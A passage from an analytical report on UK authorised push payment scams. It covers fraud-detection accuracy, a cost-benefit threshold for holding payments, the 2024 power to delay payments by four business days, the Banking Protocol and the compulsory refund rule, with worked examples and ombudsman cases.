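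Pay.UK doesn't define the 5:1 ratio, but it most naturally means five genuine payments flagged for each fraudulent one, so one flag in six is right. To reach that ratio while catching 60% of scams, the illustrative model could wrongly flag only about 1 genuine payment in 3,800. That would be a very good result, though the pilot's data may have contained more fraud than the network as a whole, which would make the ratio easier to reach.

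"Uplift" is also unclear. It could mean 40% more fraud than the banks were already catching, or 40% of the fraud they were missing. If the banks were catching a quarter of all fraud, the first would raise that share by 10 percentage points and the second by 30. The suppliers' accounts support the second reading. Visa says it found 54% of the fraudulent payments that had already passed the banks' systems. Electronic Payments International, a trade publication, reports that Featurespace found 43% of the missed fraud, worth £138.7 million, at the same 5:1 ratio.

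All these figures come from companies with a service to sell or, in Pay.UK's case, a project to promote. Visa's forecast that its service could prevent up to £330 million of APP scam losses a year looks too high. British APP losses in 2023 were £459.7 million, and 54% of that is £248 million. The forecast matches 54% of the combined losses from APP scams and unauthorised remote banking fraud. It also assumes that flagging a payment always prevents the loss, which the pilot couldn't test because it used old payments, so there were no customers to call.

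Mastercard's *Prevent, Protect and Recover* (2025) says that 15 banks, which handle 90% of British account-to-account payments, use the company's Consumer Fraud Risk service. Mastercard credits the service with a key role in cutting APP cases by 20% in 2024. UK Finance has since revised its figures, which now show a fall of less than half a percent, from 232,427 cases in 2023 to 231,474 in 2024. In 2025 the number rose to 248,070. The service may still have stopped many scams, since cases might otherwise have risen faster, but the national totals no longer support Mastercard's claim.

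Project Hertha, a study by the Bank of England and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, discloses more about its method. The team generated artificial records of 308 million payments among 1.8 million accounts and hid 2,000 money-laundering schemes of ten types in them, according to the BIS Innovation Hub's *Project Hertha*. The models scored accounts in laundering networks and were not designed to identify victims' payments. The result is therefore relevant to the part of a payment's score that comes from the receiving account.

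When each method flagged the same number of accounts, banks working alone found 44% of the illicit ones. The operator of the payment system, which could see payments between banks but knew little about each customer, found 39%. Banks that added the operator's scores to their own models found 49%. The gain was largest for types of scheme absent from the training data, where the share found rose from 33% to 41%.

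Hertha also measured how the error rate rose as the operator's model caught more illicit accounts. When the model flagged only the 500 riskiest accounts, 5% of those were legitimate. When it flagged enough accounts to find 51% of the illicit ones, 73% of the flagged accounts were legitimate. Models without labelled examples, which looked for unusual behaviour, found only 6% of illicit accounts. Between 92% and 95% of their flags were wrong, because most unusual payments, such as buying a camper van, are legitimate.

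These results are encouraging, but the test was easier than detecting scams. In Hertha's artificial data, 1 in 2,500 payments was criminal, whereas about 1 in 11,400 real Faster Payments was a scam. Experts also designed the criminal schemes, so the models were looking for crimes that someone had already thought of. According to the report, many real alert systems for money laundering reportedly have false positive rates as high as 95%, the same as in the worked example.

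The newest independent evidence, from Frontier Economics in June 2026, covers what firms do but can't show how accurate they are, because Frontier had no comparable figures on genuine payments held. Twenty firms reported expanding their own monitoring and profiling systems since April 2023. One said it had held more payments after the refund rules changed, but its checks had become faster and caught fewer genuine payments. Real-time data sharing between banks, which Hertha's results support, remains limited, and efforts to make it compulsory have stalled.

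### Where the threshold should go

Nineteen genuine payments stopped per scam may be too many or too few. It depends on how much each mistake costs.

Let p be the chance that a payment is a scam, L the loss if it is, s the chance that a hold prevents that loss, and C the cost of the hold to a genuine payer. Holding the payment saves p × s × L on average, because a hold only helps if the payment is a scam and the hold works. It costs (1 − p) × C, because the payer is genuine with probability 1 − p. A hold is worthwhile when

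p × s × L > (1 − p) × C.

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (sL + C) > C. The bank should therefore hold the payment when p is greater than

p* = C / (C + sL).

If the loss is £5,000, the hold has a 40% chance of working and the cost to a genuine payer is £20, p* is 20 / 2,020, or about 1%. A bank should then be willing to hold a payment that is 99% likely to be genuine. The table shows how p* changes, using illustrative values of s and C.

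| Payment | Loss (L) | Chance the hold works (s) | Cost to a genuine payer (C) | Threshold (p*) | Genuine holds per scam at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large transfer | £5,000 | 0.4 | £20 | 1.0% | 100 |
| Large transfer, well-coached customer | £5,000 | 0.1 | £20 | 3.8% | 25 |
| Average Faster Payments scam payment in 2025 | £950 | 0.4 | £20 | 5.0% | 19 |
| Camper van, seller will wait | £12,000 | 0.4 | £20 | 0.4% | 240 |
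| Camper van, another buyer at six | £12,000 | 0.4 | £500 | 9.4% | 10 |

On payments of average size, the illustrative model only breaks even, because it stops 19 genuine payments for each scam, the most that those costs justify. That ratio is an average over everything the model flags. Payments just above its threshold are less likely to be scams than the others it flags, so holding them would cost more than it saved, and the bank should raise the threshold for small payments.

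The camper van rows differ only in how much the buyer loses if the payment is delayed. The bank can't learn this from a risk score, so it has to ask him. A scammer will also say that the payment is urgent, so the buyer's answer can't settle whether to delay it, but a bank that never asks will treat losing the van like a £20 inconvenience.

Both s and C depend on what happens during the hold. A phone call within ten minutes might raise s and keep C near zero, while leaving a payment in a queue over a weekend does little for the victim and may cause a genuine payer serious trouble. Faster review makes it reasonable to hold more payments. L is also larger than the sum stolen. In a survey of victims that Frontier cites, only 15% said being scammed had not affected them in the long term.

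The formula counts the harm to everyone, but a bank will mostly consider the harm to itself. If it loses nothing from a scam but loses something by annoying a customer, its threshold rises to 100% and it has no financial reason to hold any payment, though in practice regulators and its reputation give it some reason. If it has to refund scam losses but isn't affected by the customer's inconvenience, its threshold falls to zero and it would hold any payment with the slightest chance of being a scam.

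The cost of staff time stops the bank from going that far. Suppose the bank must cover half of a £5,000 loss and each hold costs it £5 in staff time. With s still at 0.4, holding is worth it to the bank when p × 0.4 × £2,500 exceeds £5, so when p is above 0.5%. If the bank also counted the other half of the loss and the £20 cost to genuine payers, the threshold would be about 1.2%. The bank would hold many payments with p between those two figures, at its customers' expense.

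Frontier's findings fit this reasoning. Before refunds became compulsory in October 2024, some British firms were already refunding most scam victims, while others were not. The change increased liability most for the second group, where six of 12 firms reported introducing or changing payment delays, compared with two of 11 in the first group. These numbers are small, and Frontier calls its classification of the firms' own descriptions subjective. It also can't tell whether firms now delay too many payments or delayed too few before.

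### What a wrong hold costs

Complaints to the Financial Ombudsman Service give some idea of C, the cost of a wrong hold, although only for customers who were angry enough to complain. In *DRN 5831844*, NatWest held a payment by Mrs K and later released it. The ombudsman awarded her £119 on top of the £50 the bank had already paid, £169 in total, and told her that the hold had left no fraud marker on her credit file. If every wrong hold of a £5,000 payment cost the customer £169, the threshold would be nearly 8%.

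In *DRN 6031899*, Lloyds blocked Mr W's payment to a company he believed was genuine. An adviser suggested paying by debit card, which would give him more protection in a dispute. When he tried another transfer on 5 June, Lloyds blocked that too and sent him to a branch because it couldn't verify him by phone. Mr W complained of embarrassment as well as inconvenience. The formula has no good way to include the embarrassment of being treated as a possible scam victim in front of other customers.

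Sometimes a flagged payment leads a bank to block the customer's whole account. According to *DRN 5885237*, NatWest called Mr T several times about a flagged payment and remained concerned. It then blocked his account until he completed another identity check, though he said he had already passed security and verified the payment. He said the block caused him financial loss.

Customers don't always win these complaints. In *DRN 5973684*, Mr D argued that Halifax's policy of flagging payments was itself wrong. The ombudsman found his frustration understandable but agreed with an investigator that Halifax need do nothing more, and said making rules for banks is the regulator's job. New Zealand's Banking Ombudsman also rejected a customer's complaint about a delay, in a case involving far more money. According to Scoop's *Fraud Check Delays Well Worth The Inconvenience, Says Banking Ombudsman*,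 the customer wanted to transfer $500,000 to buy gold, and his bank refused while it checked for fraud. He later said the exchange rate had moved and the gold had cost him more. The Banking Ombudsman found that the bank was entitled to refuse during its checks.

Under decisions like these, the customer bears most of the loss from a wrong hold if the bank's suspicion was reasonable. That may be fair in a single case, but it gives the bank little reason to consider customers' losses when it sets its threshold for holding payments.

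Businesses can lose more. A payment firm told Frontier that stopping a company's transfers may disrupt payroll, supply chains or property deals. Frontier also heard about friction in "Pay by Bank" purchases, where a shopper pays a shop by direct transfer. Some involved up to 16 screens, and when one firm began asking first-time payers to use a card reader, the share of purchases completed fell by around 10 percentage points. Another customer lost access to online banking after a £13 "Pay by Bank" purchase. Losing access can be serious for some customers. A consumer group described a victim with very limited mobility who relied heavily on online banking when the bank froze her account.

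In September 2025, Thai authorities and banks froze accounts they suspected scam money had passed through, including, by mistake, those of shopkeepers and online sellers who had simply received a customer's payment. Some traders stopped accepting transfers and asked for cash. After complaints, the Bank of Thailand, the central bank, moved towards holding only the suspect sum and leaving the rest of the account usable.

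These were freezes on recipients, so they are poor evidence of what happens when a bank delays one payer's order. They do show how much more harm a blocked account can cause than a single held payment. A seller cannot know where a buyer's money came from.

### The rules on automated decisions

In Britain, data protection law sets the main legal limit on letting software make these decisions, and the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 loosened it. Previously, a firm could use software alone to make a decision with a legal or similarly significant effect on someone only if a contract required it, the law authorised it or the person had explicitly consented. The Act now generally allows such decisions, but the firm must tell the person about the decision, let them put their case and contest it, and have a human review it if they ask.

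Stricter rules remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. They would matter to a bank whose model took account of a customer's dementia. The Act also created a list of "recognised legitimate interests", including the prevention of crime, for which firms can process data without weighing this against the person's own interests. But a firm that relies on this legal ground can't make a significant decision by software alone.

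A ten-minute hold on a small payment is probably not a significant decision, but a blocked account or a late house deposit could well be. The rules apply only if no human is meaningfully involved. A reviewer who talks to the customer before releasing or refusing a payment would normally count as meaningful involvement, but one who approves every flag without looking probably would not. The safeguards are also slow for payments. The camper van buyer may have a right to a human review, but a review the next morning would be too late to help him.

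The European Union has kept the older, stricter rule, and its Court of Justice has read it broadly. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company, the court held that producing a score can be an automated decision if someone else relies heavily on it. By that reasoning, a company that sells fraud scores to banks might be making the decision even though the bank imposes the hold. British courts don't have to follow the ruling.

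The EU's AI Act classes software that assesses people's creditworthiness as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, records and human oversight, but it explicitly excludes systems that detect financial fraud from that category. The exception is understandable, because heavy obligations could slow down changes to fraud models, which have to keep up with new scams. Still, a model that wrongly freezes an account can hurt a customer as much as one that wrongly refuses a loan. The Act doesn't require suppliers of fraud models to meet the high-risk standards for accuracy, and it gives customers no new way to find out how often the models are wrong.

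### When a customer's AI agent gives the order

Some customers will soon leave payments to an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks for them. The buyer might ask one to find a camper van under £12,000 and pay for it. Much of what a bank uses to spot a scam would then be missing or misleading. The agent makes no phone calls, never hesitates over a screen and may connect from a data centre. It may also routinely pay new sellers at three in the morning. A model trained on people's habits could flag most of the agent's payments, or hardly any once it has been retrained on them.

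A scammer could also deceive an agent with a convincing listing or with instructions hidden in a web page that the agent reads. If the agent sends the money, the bank has to work out whether, under the Payment Services Regulations, the customer consented to the payment. A customer who gave an agent a budget may have agreed to pay for a van without agreeing to pay this seller. *Philipp* gives little help, because its exception concerns human agents who steal from the people they act for, and a program that has been fooled is not dishonest.

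A hold should work better here in one respect, because the scammer has been dealing with the software and hasn't coached the customer, frightened him or told him to distrust the bank. When staff ring him and describe the listing, he can judge it with a clear head. The agent could also give the bank a record of what it was asked to do and what it found, which would be more informative than a coached customer's answers. In the formula, s would be higher, which strengthens the case for a short hold. This advantage disappears if the customer has also left the agent to answer the bank.

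A bank could agree limits on an agent's payments with the customer in advance, such as a maximum amount or a rule that the customer must personally confirm any new payee. Holding every payment instead would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

The Financial Conduct Authority has so far promised only to review the regulations on payments and electronic money, according to a summary by Carr, Davis and colleagues (2026) of the regulator's priorities, published on 25 March 2026. The review will consider whether to change existing rules or write new ones to support payments by AI agents.

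## Britain's power to delay a payment for up to four business days

*The Payment Services Regulations 2017* gave a British bank only until the end of the next business day to pay or refuse a customer's order, even if it thought a scammer had deceived the customer. HM Treasury relaxed that deadline in *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024*, which took effect on 30 October 2024. A bank with reasonable grounds to suspect a scam may now hold the payment until the end of the fourth business day after it receives the order, but it has no duty to do so.

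### From Monday to Friday

The bank can use this power only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect that the customer placed the order after fraud or dishonesty by someone else. It must establish those grounds by the end of the next business day, before the ordinary payment deadline passes.

The bank may use the extra time only to contact the customer or a "relevant third party" and work out whether to make the payment. That comes close to Feinberg's case for a temporary intervention. Ministers also had persuasion in mind. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) describes the delay as time to "break the spell" of the fraudster.

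Suppose the camper van buyer orders his £12,000 payment on a Monday and the bank's software flags it. The bank can hold the payment past the old deadline, the end of Tuesday, only if by then it has reasonable grounds for suspicion and has told him that it is holding the payment, why, and what it needs from him. It can then continue its enquiries, but it must pay or refuse by the end of Friday.

If a phone call on Wednesday morning resolves the bank's doubts about a payment, the bank should send the money that morning. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) guidance on the power, FG24/6, *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), rules out a policy of waiting until the fourth day.

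HM Treasury's announcement, *New powers for banks to combat fraudsters*, described the change as an extra 72 hours, but the Regulations set the limit in business days. If the buyer orders the payment on a Thursday, the delay can last until the following Wednesday. If he orders it on the Thursday before Easter, the delay can last until Friday of the next week, eight days later.

The power covers sterling payments within the UK that the customer orders electronically. It excludes card payments, direct debits and international transfers, so it would not have applied to Mrs Philipp's payments to the Emirates. It also does not seem to protect some of the people whose consent is weakest. The man with dementia who keeps paying an honest roofer is not being defrauded. A woman whose partner forces her to send him money is the victim of threats, which are not obviously "fraud or dishonesty", though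 blackmail over an invented debt probably would be. To delay payments like these, a bank needs another legal ground, such as a term in its contract.

Larger businesses can agree with their bank that the power won't apply to them. Consumers, charities and the smallest firms can't opt out in advance, even if they would rather risk a scam than a delay.

### What counts as reasonable grounds

The FCA interprets "reasonable grounds to suspect" as more than speculation but less than knowledge. The suspicion needs "an objective factual foundation". The FCA also warns banks not to confuse unusual payments with suspicious ones, since customers with regular habits sometimes make unusual payments and some customers have no regular habits. An unusual payment justifies further enquiry, and the bank must then judge whether what it learns is suspicious.

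That distinction matters for fraud software because a model often detects only that a payment is unusual. The FCA expects banks to consider the results of such tools along with their own intelligence and the circumstances of the payment, and to set the tools up so that they disrupt few genuine payments. It doesn't specify a score or probability high enough to justify a delay.

If one in twenty payments with a given risk score has proved to be a scam, that 5% chance could support a suspicion, since people can reasonably suspect things they think are probably untrue. The barristers Evans and Patel (2024), in *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, compare the test to the one for police stop and search, where an officer needs some factual basis but not persuasive evidence. They also ask whether a bank could suspect every cryptocurrency payment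 if 1% of them resulted from fraud. The Treasury's memorandum suggests not, because it says banks can't use the power to "derisk" whole categories of payment.

So the grounds for a delay probably have to concern the particular payment, and a bank may have such grounds for one payment but not for another with the same score. If the model scored the van payment highly because another bank had reported fraud on the seller's account, the bank could cite that report. If the score reflected only a large sum, a new payee and a late hour, the bank would know little more than that the payment was unusual.

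The Regulations require no grounds for suspicion until the end of Tuesday, so a score can prompt the first call on Monday, and the bank then has a day or so to find firmer evidence. The buyer might admit that he has never seen the van, or the bank might learn that the seller's account is a week old.

A bank also has to be able to explain a delay afterwards. The FCA tells firms to record their grounds for each delay, and Evans and Patel warn that a bank relying on artificial intelligence may have to show how the software reached its result. A record containing only a number would be hard to defend to an ombudsman.

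The FCA's September 2024 draft, *Authorised Push Payment Fraud*, was more specific. It listed factors that might raise the risk of a scam, including payments to a new payee that didn't fit the customer's usual spending, a payee name that didn't match the account, evidence that the receiving account quickly passed money on, and a customer unwilling to explain what checks they had made. It also described common scams, such as the "safe account" and the fake romance.

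Most of the firms and groups that commented on the list wanted the FCA to change or remove it. They said it left out important kinds of fraud, would soon be out of date, and might make banks feel obliged to delay any payment that matched an item. The FCA agreed and replaced the list with general principles and a recommendation to follow industry alerts. Some respondents had supported the list because they thought it would protect genuine payments, but this is doubtful because the first factor describes almost anyone buying a camper van. Still, customers could have used a published list to challenge a delay, and now they can rely only on the general test.

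Payment firms also persuaded the FCA to drop a draft requirement that staff show they had taken reasonable steps to understand a payment's nature, purpose, amount and destination, and any criminal links of the payee. In *EMA response to GC24/5* (2024), the Electronic Money Association, the trade body for payment firms such as PayPal and Revolut, called the requirements overly bureaucratic and said an experienced analyst could reasonably suspect fraud from known patterns and the customer's behaviour. It also objected that the draft had borrowed its standard from money-laundering rules, which in its view require far more suspicion. The FCA confirmed that the test for delaying a payment is separate from the money-laundering test.

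### Interest and charges, but not the van

A bank that uses the power must cover any charges and interest the customer has to pay because of the delay, whether or not the payment goes through. In the FCA's view, this includes charges from third parties. If a hold makes a customer late with a credit card bill, the bank that held the payment owes them the late fee and the interest. The held money should keep earning interest in the customer's account, though the customer can't spend it.

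The customer gets nothing for a lost opportunity, according to the Treasury's memorandum. The FCA gives the example of an investment that the customer couldn't make in time. If the camper van goes to another buyer at six o'clock, the customer can claim under this rule only for any fees or interest the delay caused him, which may be nothing. The Treasury argues that the liability encourages banks to use the power carefully, but it can't encourage them much if the customers with the most to lose are owed nothing.

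The Electronic Money Association, a trade body, argued in *EMA Comments on draft SI enabling delay in payments* (April 2024) that a firm that had followed the rules should not have to pay other companies' charges, because the delay was for the customer's protection. It later complained that firms would need complex new systems to refund mostly trivial amounts of interest, and asked for a threshold below which they would owe nothing. The government made neither change. The trade body had a point about the small sums, but customers shouldn't have to pay late fees for a delay they didn't choose.

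The Financial Services Consumer Panel (2024), which advises the FCA on consumers' interests, accepted the narrow rule on condition that customers could reach the bank easily, banks released money as soon as they were reassured, and the FCA kept monitoring the banks. The consumer group Which? similarly asked for reasons specific enough for the customer to understand and an easy way to discuss the delay. The Regulations don't spell out either requirement, but the FCA's guidance partly covers both. Under the guidance, a notice should normally explain the grounds for suspicion, and a bank will probably need staff whom customers can talk to in real time.

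The compensation limit protects a bank only if it stayed within the power. Evans and Patel point out that a bank whose suspicion was unreasonable is late in carrying out its customer's order, and might owe far more than interest and charges. The buyer who lost the van may therefore be able to recover his loss, but only if the bank lacked reasonable grounds. A lot of money can depend on the vague test in the previous section, and a customer who wants to dispute the delay needs to know what the bank's grounds were.

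### What payment firms and lawyers object to

Open-banking firms, which send "Pay by Bank" payment orders to a shopper's bank on the shopper's behalf, had the most specific complaint. If the bank delays the payment, the shop receives no money and may treat the sale as cancelled, and then the payment arrives days later. The open-banking firm can't cancel the order in the meantime. The Electronic Money Association wanted payments to shops excluded from the power, or at least wanted banks to notify the open-banking firm immediately whenever they held one.

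The FCA replied that it couldn't use guidance to exempt any kind of payment and had no power to change the cancellation rules. It didn't require banks to notify open-banking firms, but said it would consider the idea in its wider work on open banking. It told banks to treat orders sent through these firms like any others unless they had objective evidence for treating them differently.

Fully exempting open banking payments would have been hard to defend, because scammers use them too. Open Banking (2026) reports that the value of fraud was still higher in the first quarter of 2026 than a year before, although the average loss had fallen to £676 per case. Banks also reported newer tricks, including fake refunds and payment links. But notifying the shop's payment firm of a delay would be a small burden, and the shop could then set the goods aside.

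Some payment firms feared that banks would use the power against them. In Vixio's *UK's 72-Hour Payment Delay Rules Disappoint Industry* (2024), John Burns, a former regulator, answered that sending money to an account at a payment firm is not in itself grounds for suspicion, and that firms with evidence of unfair delays should take it to the FCA. Others quoted in the article worried about late mortgage payments and damaged credit records. The bank would have to refund the late fee on a mortgage, but the refund wouldn't repair the customer's credit record.

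Ryta Zasiekina, the founder of a payments consultancy, argued that better AI detection would make delays less necessary. She is partly right, because a more accurate model would flag fewer genuine payments. But a person would still need time to explain to a customer why the fund manager they have been messaging for two months doesn't exist.

The lawyers' objections concern what happens when the delay ends. Evans and Patel ask whether a bank whose customer never answers must pay at the end of the fourth day, or whether the silence is itself a sign of fraud. Banks asked the FCA what to do if they were still suspicious on the fourth day but had learned nothing new. The FCA answered that the power to delay doesn't alter the rules on refusal. A bank that wants to refuse the payment at that point therefore has to pay unless it has a term in its contract, like the one Barclays had in 2018, or some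 other legal reason to refuse.

Evans and Patel also suggest that the power might indirectly create a duty. Suppose the police send a bank a detailed report about an account, and the bank goes on sending customers' money there. A victim could argue that a bank with a power to delay must at least use it reasonably. That argument would matter most to people with no right to a refund. But it would be in tension with the decision in *Philipp*, and the Regulations, under which a bank "may" delay a payment, give it little support.

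### How many payments the power affects

The Treasury's best estimate was a gain of £115.5 million over ten years, or about £11.5 million a year, which is 2.5% of what APP scams cost victims in 2023. *The Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024), a review by the Regulatory Policy Committee, which checks the government's cost estimates, gives the total as £87.7 million in the prices the committee uses. Of this, payment firms save £86.3 million in refunds they no longer have to make, and customers save £1.4 million in excess charges. The Treasury discussed the cost of delaying genuine payments but subtracted nothing for it.

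The committee also reports UK Finance's estimates that between 0.04% and 0.24% of payments, or 2.7 million to 16.4 million, set off a fraud alert. The illustrative model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of genuine payments was therefore realistic in this respect. The Treasury first put the number of flagged payments at 16 million to 27 million because of a spreadsheet error.

Most flagged payments won't need a long hold. In a paper from about 2022, when it was lobbying for the power, UK Finance assumed that one alert in ten might take longer than the old deadline allowed. Applying that share to the committee's range gives between 270,000 and 1.6 million payments a year. The paper's percentages don't support UK Finance's estimate that this would happen to less than one payment in a million.

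The committee rated the Treasury's plan for monitoring the power "weak". It also noted that the Treasury had compared its proposal only with doing nothing, and could have considered a different number of days. The FCA said in its final guidance that it would first collect data through its normal supervision of firms and consult later on a permanent system. The Consumer Panel wanted firms to report how often they delay payments, so that the FCA could spot firms that delayed them needlessly.

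The FCA tells firms to record how long each delay lasted, what the payment was worth, whether the customer was vulnerable and whether the firm made or refused the payment. Those records won't show how often the firm was right. A payment released after two days may still have gone to a scammer, and a refused payment may have been legitimate. The FCA mentioned counting true and false positives in its draft. Those counts would be more useful, but a bank would have to follow up with its customers months later to get them right.

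### What the extra days add

UK Finance's paper has some of the most direct evidence on whether extra time helps. One firm had already decided to hold payments beyond the next business day, at its own legal risk. Of the scams it confirmed after an alert, it resolved 92% on the same day, 2% on the next and about 5% later. On those figures, the new power would help with about one confirmed scam in twenty.

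That may understate the power's value. Purchase scams, which are mostly small, seldom need a long hold because a bank can usually settle them in one conversation. UK Finance expected the extra days to matter for investment and romance scams, where the sums are large and the victim may have trusted the scammer for months. In 2021, investment scams made up 6% of cases at seven large firms but 22% of the money lost. On the other hand, the firm could count only the scams it had confirmed, so its figures leave out customers who lied well enough to get their payments released.

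A second firm cancelled any payment it couldn't resolve by the end of the next business day. It resolved 62% of its alerts in time and cancelled the payments behind the other 38%. Customers later resubmitted payments equal to 8% of all alerts, and the firm never learned what happened to the remaining 30%. Some of those customers may have realised they were being scammed. Others might have paid through another bank or given up on a legitimate purchase. UK Finance presents this as an argument for a longer hold, because a bank that cancels a payment also ends its conversation with the customer. That seems right, but the figures fit several explanations.

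Four business days is short compared with how long people go on believing a scammer. At one large bank in 2021, according to UK Finance, victims took an average of 5.6 days to report a scam by someone posing as the police or their bank, and 53 days to report an investment scam. Many of them probably heard no serious challenge to the scammer's story in that time, so a good conversation might have shortened it. But if the bank only waits, the customer will usually still want to pay after four business days.

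Routine warnings don't seem to be enough for these customers. According to UK Finance, about a tenth of payments go to new payees, and customers routinely see a warning before making them. Most people who lose money to a new payee have therefore seen a warning and paid anyway. Warnings do stop some people, who never become victims, so the customers left for a bank to call are largely those a warning has already failed to stop.

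### Calling the police to the counter

Banks were stopping scams in person before they had the power to delay payments. Under the Banking Protocol, which UK Finance, National Trading Standards and the police developed in 2016, branch staff learn to recognise when a customer may be under a criminal's influence. They then make an emergency call to the local police, who come to the branch.

In 2025, staff made 12,034 such calls, according to UK Finance, and the scheme stopped criminals taking £58.8 million, about £4,900 per call. The police made 136 arrests, roughly one for every 88 calls. Since it began, the scheme has led to more than 81,000 calls and 1,662 arrests and has stopped criminals taking £433 million. The money figures are probably too high, because customers stopped at the counter can sometimes pay later by another route.

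The scheme worked well in one case from April 2025. Two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 for work on their gutters returned to their branch because the roofers wanted another £15,000. A member of staff called the police. The roofers had followed the customers to the bank, and officers arrested them in their van outside.

Few cases are that simple, and branch staff now see few of the payments that scam victims make. Action Fraud's *Bank branch staff and police team up to stop £19 million* reports that the scheme typically helps people aged 65 or over and has been extended to telephone and online banking. Under the extension, a bank that can't talk a customer out of a suspicious payment asks them to come to a branch. If the customer can't come, the police visit them at home while the bank holds the payment.

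The old deadline made this difficult. Police forces would commit only to visiting and reporting back within 72 hours, and some banks stayed out of the extended scheme because it could make them break the next-day rule. The extra three business days roughly match the time the police asked for. This is the clearest use of the delay, because the bank is waiting for the police to arrive.

Under a separate arrangement, police forces also tell banks about people whose circumstances make them easier to defraud. Banks and payment firms received 741 of these notices in 2025, and 32 of the 45 forces took part.

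### Customers who defend the scammer

UK Finance's paper describes three customers who resisted their bank. UK Finance chose these examples to support its argument for the power, so they can't show how often an intervention works, but they give some idea of what changes a person's mind.

Mrs M, who was 82, wanted to send £475,000 to a man who had promised to leave her the money in his will. Her bank recognised a romance scam and refused. She proposed a joint mortgage, then offered to buy a house outright for him to live in, and then asked the bank to return the money to the investment bank it had come from so that she could send it from there. Her bank warned the investment bank, which also refused. The police eventually went to her home and contacted her family, and with her relatives' help she accepted that it was a scam.

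The second customer was trying to pay for an investment online. He answered the bank's questions, said he understood its concerns and still wanted to pay. When he refused to go to a branch, the bank sent the police to his home, where he was hostile. The officer learned enough to be sure the investment was a scam, but the man still wanted to go ahead. His wife, who had known nothing about it, asked the officer to come back the next day, when their son would be there. After the second visit, the customer rang the bank to thank it.

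In the third case, the customer was 76 and had answered a newspaper advertisement about bitcoin. Her bank warned her, blocked her account several times and called the police to the branch. Each time, she went in and confirmed that the payments were genuine, and the bank didn't think it could lawfully hold them any longer. She lost £262,000 and understood what had happened only when the scammer stopped replying.

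A pause alone didn't persuade any of the three customers. Mrs M came up with new ways to pay during hers. The two who changed their minds did so after the police had involved their relatives, and UK Finance mentions no relative in the third case. Three cases are too few to separate the effects of the family, the officer and the extra day. A bank could test this by varying what it does during a hold, for example by offering some customers a call that includes someone they trust, and comparing how much each group later loses.

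The British rules make that kind of help slightly awkward. The Regulations do not define the "relevant third party" whom a bank may contact. The FCA's examples are the police, the payee's bank and open-banking firms, and Evans and Patel presume that the phrase means people such as holders of a power of attorney. A visiting son is none of these. The bank would also need to be careful about discussing a customer's money with relatives, because one of them may be taking it.

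Customers whom a scammer has coached to lie are the hardest to protect. The ombudsman doubted that further questions would have stopped the blackmailed man who paid through Revolut. A hold at least gives the bank a second chance to ask, perhaps when the scammer isn't on the line. But the bank has to explain its suspicions to the customer, and a customer who still trusts the scammer may pass the explanation on. For this reason, the Electronic Money Association wanted firms to be allowed to leave out the details. The FCA kept the requirement, and on balance that seems right, since customers can't weigh a warning without knowing what the bank suspects.

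Banks would do better to rely less on what the customer says. The receiving bank can see the history of the payee's account, which a scammer can't change by coaching the customer. Exchanging information with that bank may therefore be the most useful thing the sending bank can do while it holds a coached customer's payment. In its draft, the FCA said the sending bank should tell the receiving bank about a delayed payment. Firms replied that they had no legal framework or shared system for doing this when a payment is first made, and the final guidance only encourages them to exchange information.

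## Britain's refund rule: making banks pay when a scam gets through

A hold can't help a customer if the software never flagged the payment, and it often can't help if a scammer has coached the customer. Since 7 October 2024, British banks and payment firms have had to refund most victims of authorised push payment (APP) scams, whether or not the firm made a mistake. The rule makes missed scams expensive for these firms but leaves them to decide how to respond, including whether and when to use their power to delay a payment for up to four business days.

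### Who gets a refund

The Payment Systems Regulator wrote the rule for Faster Payments, and the Bank of England made a similar one for CHAPS, a same-day system for large payments such as house purchases. The Faster Payments rule protects individuals, businesses with fewer than ten staff and charities with an annual income below £1 million.

The victim claims from the sending bank, normally within 13 months of the payment. The bank must usually refund the money within five business days. It can pause this deadline while it collects information, but it has to decide within 35 business days. The receiving bank then pays the sending bank half of the refund. The sending bank may deduct an excess of up to £100 and doesn't have to refund more than £85,000 per claim.

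The "consumer standard of caution" requires customers to pay attention to relevant warnings, report a suspected scam promptly, answer the bank's questions and agree to the scam being reported to the police. A bank can reject a claim only if the customer fell short of that standard through gross negligence, which the bank has to prove. If a customer's vulnerability affected their ability to protect themselves from the scam, the bank can't apply the standard or the excess. The regulator defines a vulnerable customer as someone who, because of their personal circumstances, is especially susceptible to harm, so the test doesn't depend on age.

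The rule doesn't cover international payments, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges or payments made for an unlawful purpose. It also doesn't cover transfers between two accounts belonging to the same person, unless someone else controlled the receiving account. A scammer often has the victim move money to the victim's own account at a second firm and send it on from there. The payment out of the second firm can then qualify for a refund.

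Disputes about the quality of goods don't count as scams under the rule. Payments that a violent partner demands probably don't either, because the definition requires "a fraudulent or dishonest act or course of conduct". The rule also doesn't cover a man with dementia who keeps paying an honest roofer.

### The camper van claim

Suppose the camper van doesn't exist, but the bank's software gives the £12,000 payment a low risk score and it goes straight through. The next morning the buyer goes to collect the van, finds nobody at the address and rings his bank. The bank accepts his claim and refunds £11,900, after deducting the full £100 excess. The bank where the scammer held the account pays half of the refund, so each bank loses £5,950, less anything recovered from that account. Frontier Economics found that sending firms had recovered only 16% of the value of refundable claims since the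 rule began.

If he had lost £100,000, the rule would guarantee him no more than £85,000. If he had lost £90 on a concert ticket, the excess could leave him with no refund. If the van had arrived with a worn-out gearbox, he would have had a dispute with the seller and no claim on either bank.

The answer could also change if the bank had held the payment. If a member of staff had rung him to explain that other customers had reported the seller's account for fraud, and he had still told the bank to send the money, the bank would have a fair case that he had ignored a relevant warning. The routine warning screen that customers see every time they pay someone new would be much weaker evidence. A well-conducted hold therefore either stops the scam or gives the bank evidence for refusing a refund. A customer who insists on paying after a clear explanation takes on more of the risk, which fits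 the soft paternalist's view that the decision is then his.

Splitting the refund affects how much effort each bank puts into stopping scams. If a hold has a 40% chance of stopping a scam, holding the van payment when it is a scam saves the sending bank £2,380 on average. It saves the receiving bank the same amount, but only the sending bank pays for the phone call. A sending bank that had to cover the whole loss would hold more payments. But under the threshold formula, a bank ignores most of the harm a hold does to genuine customers, which leads it to hold too many payments. Making it count only half the loss partly offsets that bias.

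### The argument before the rule

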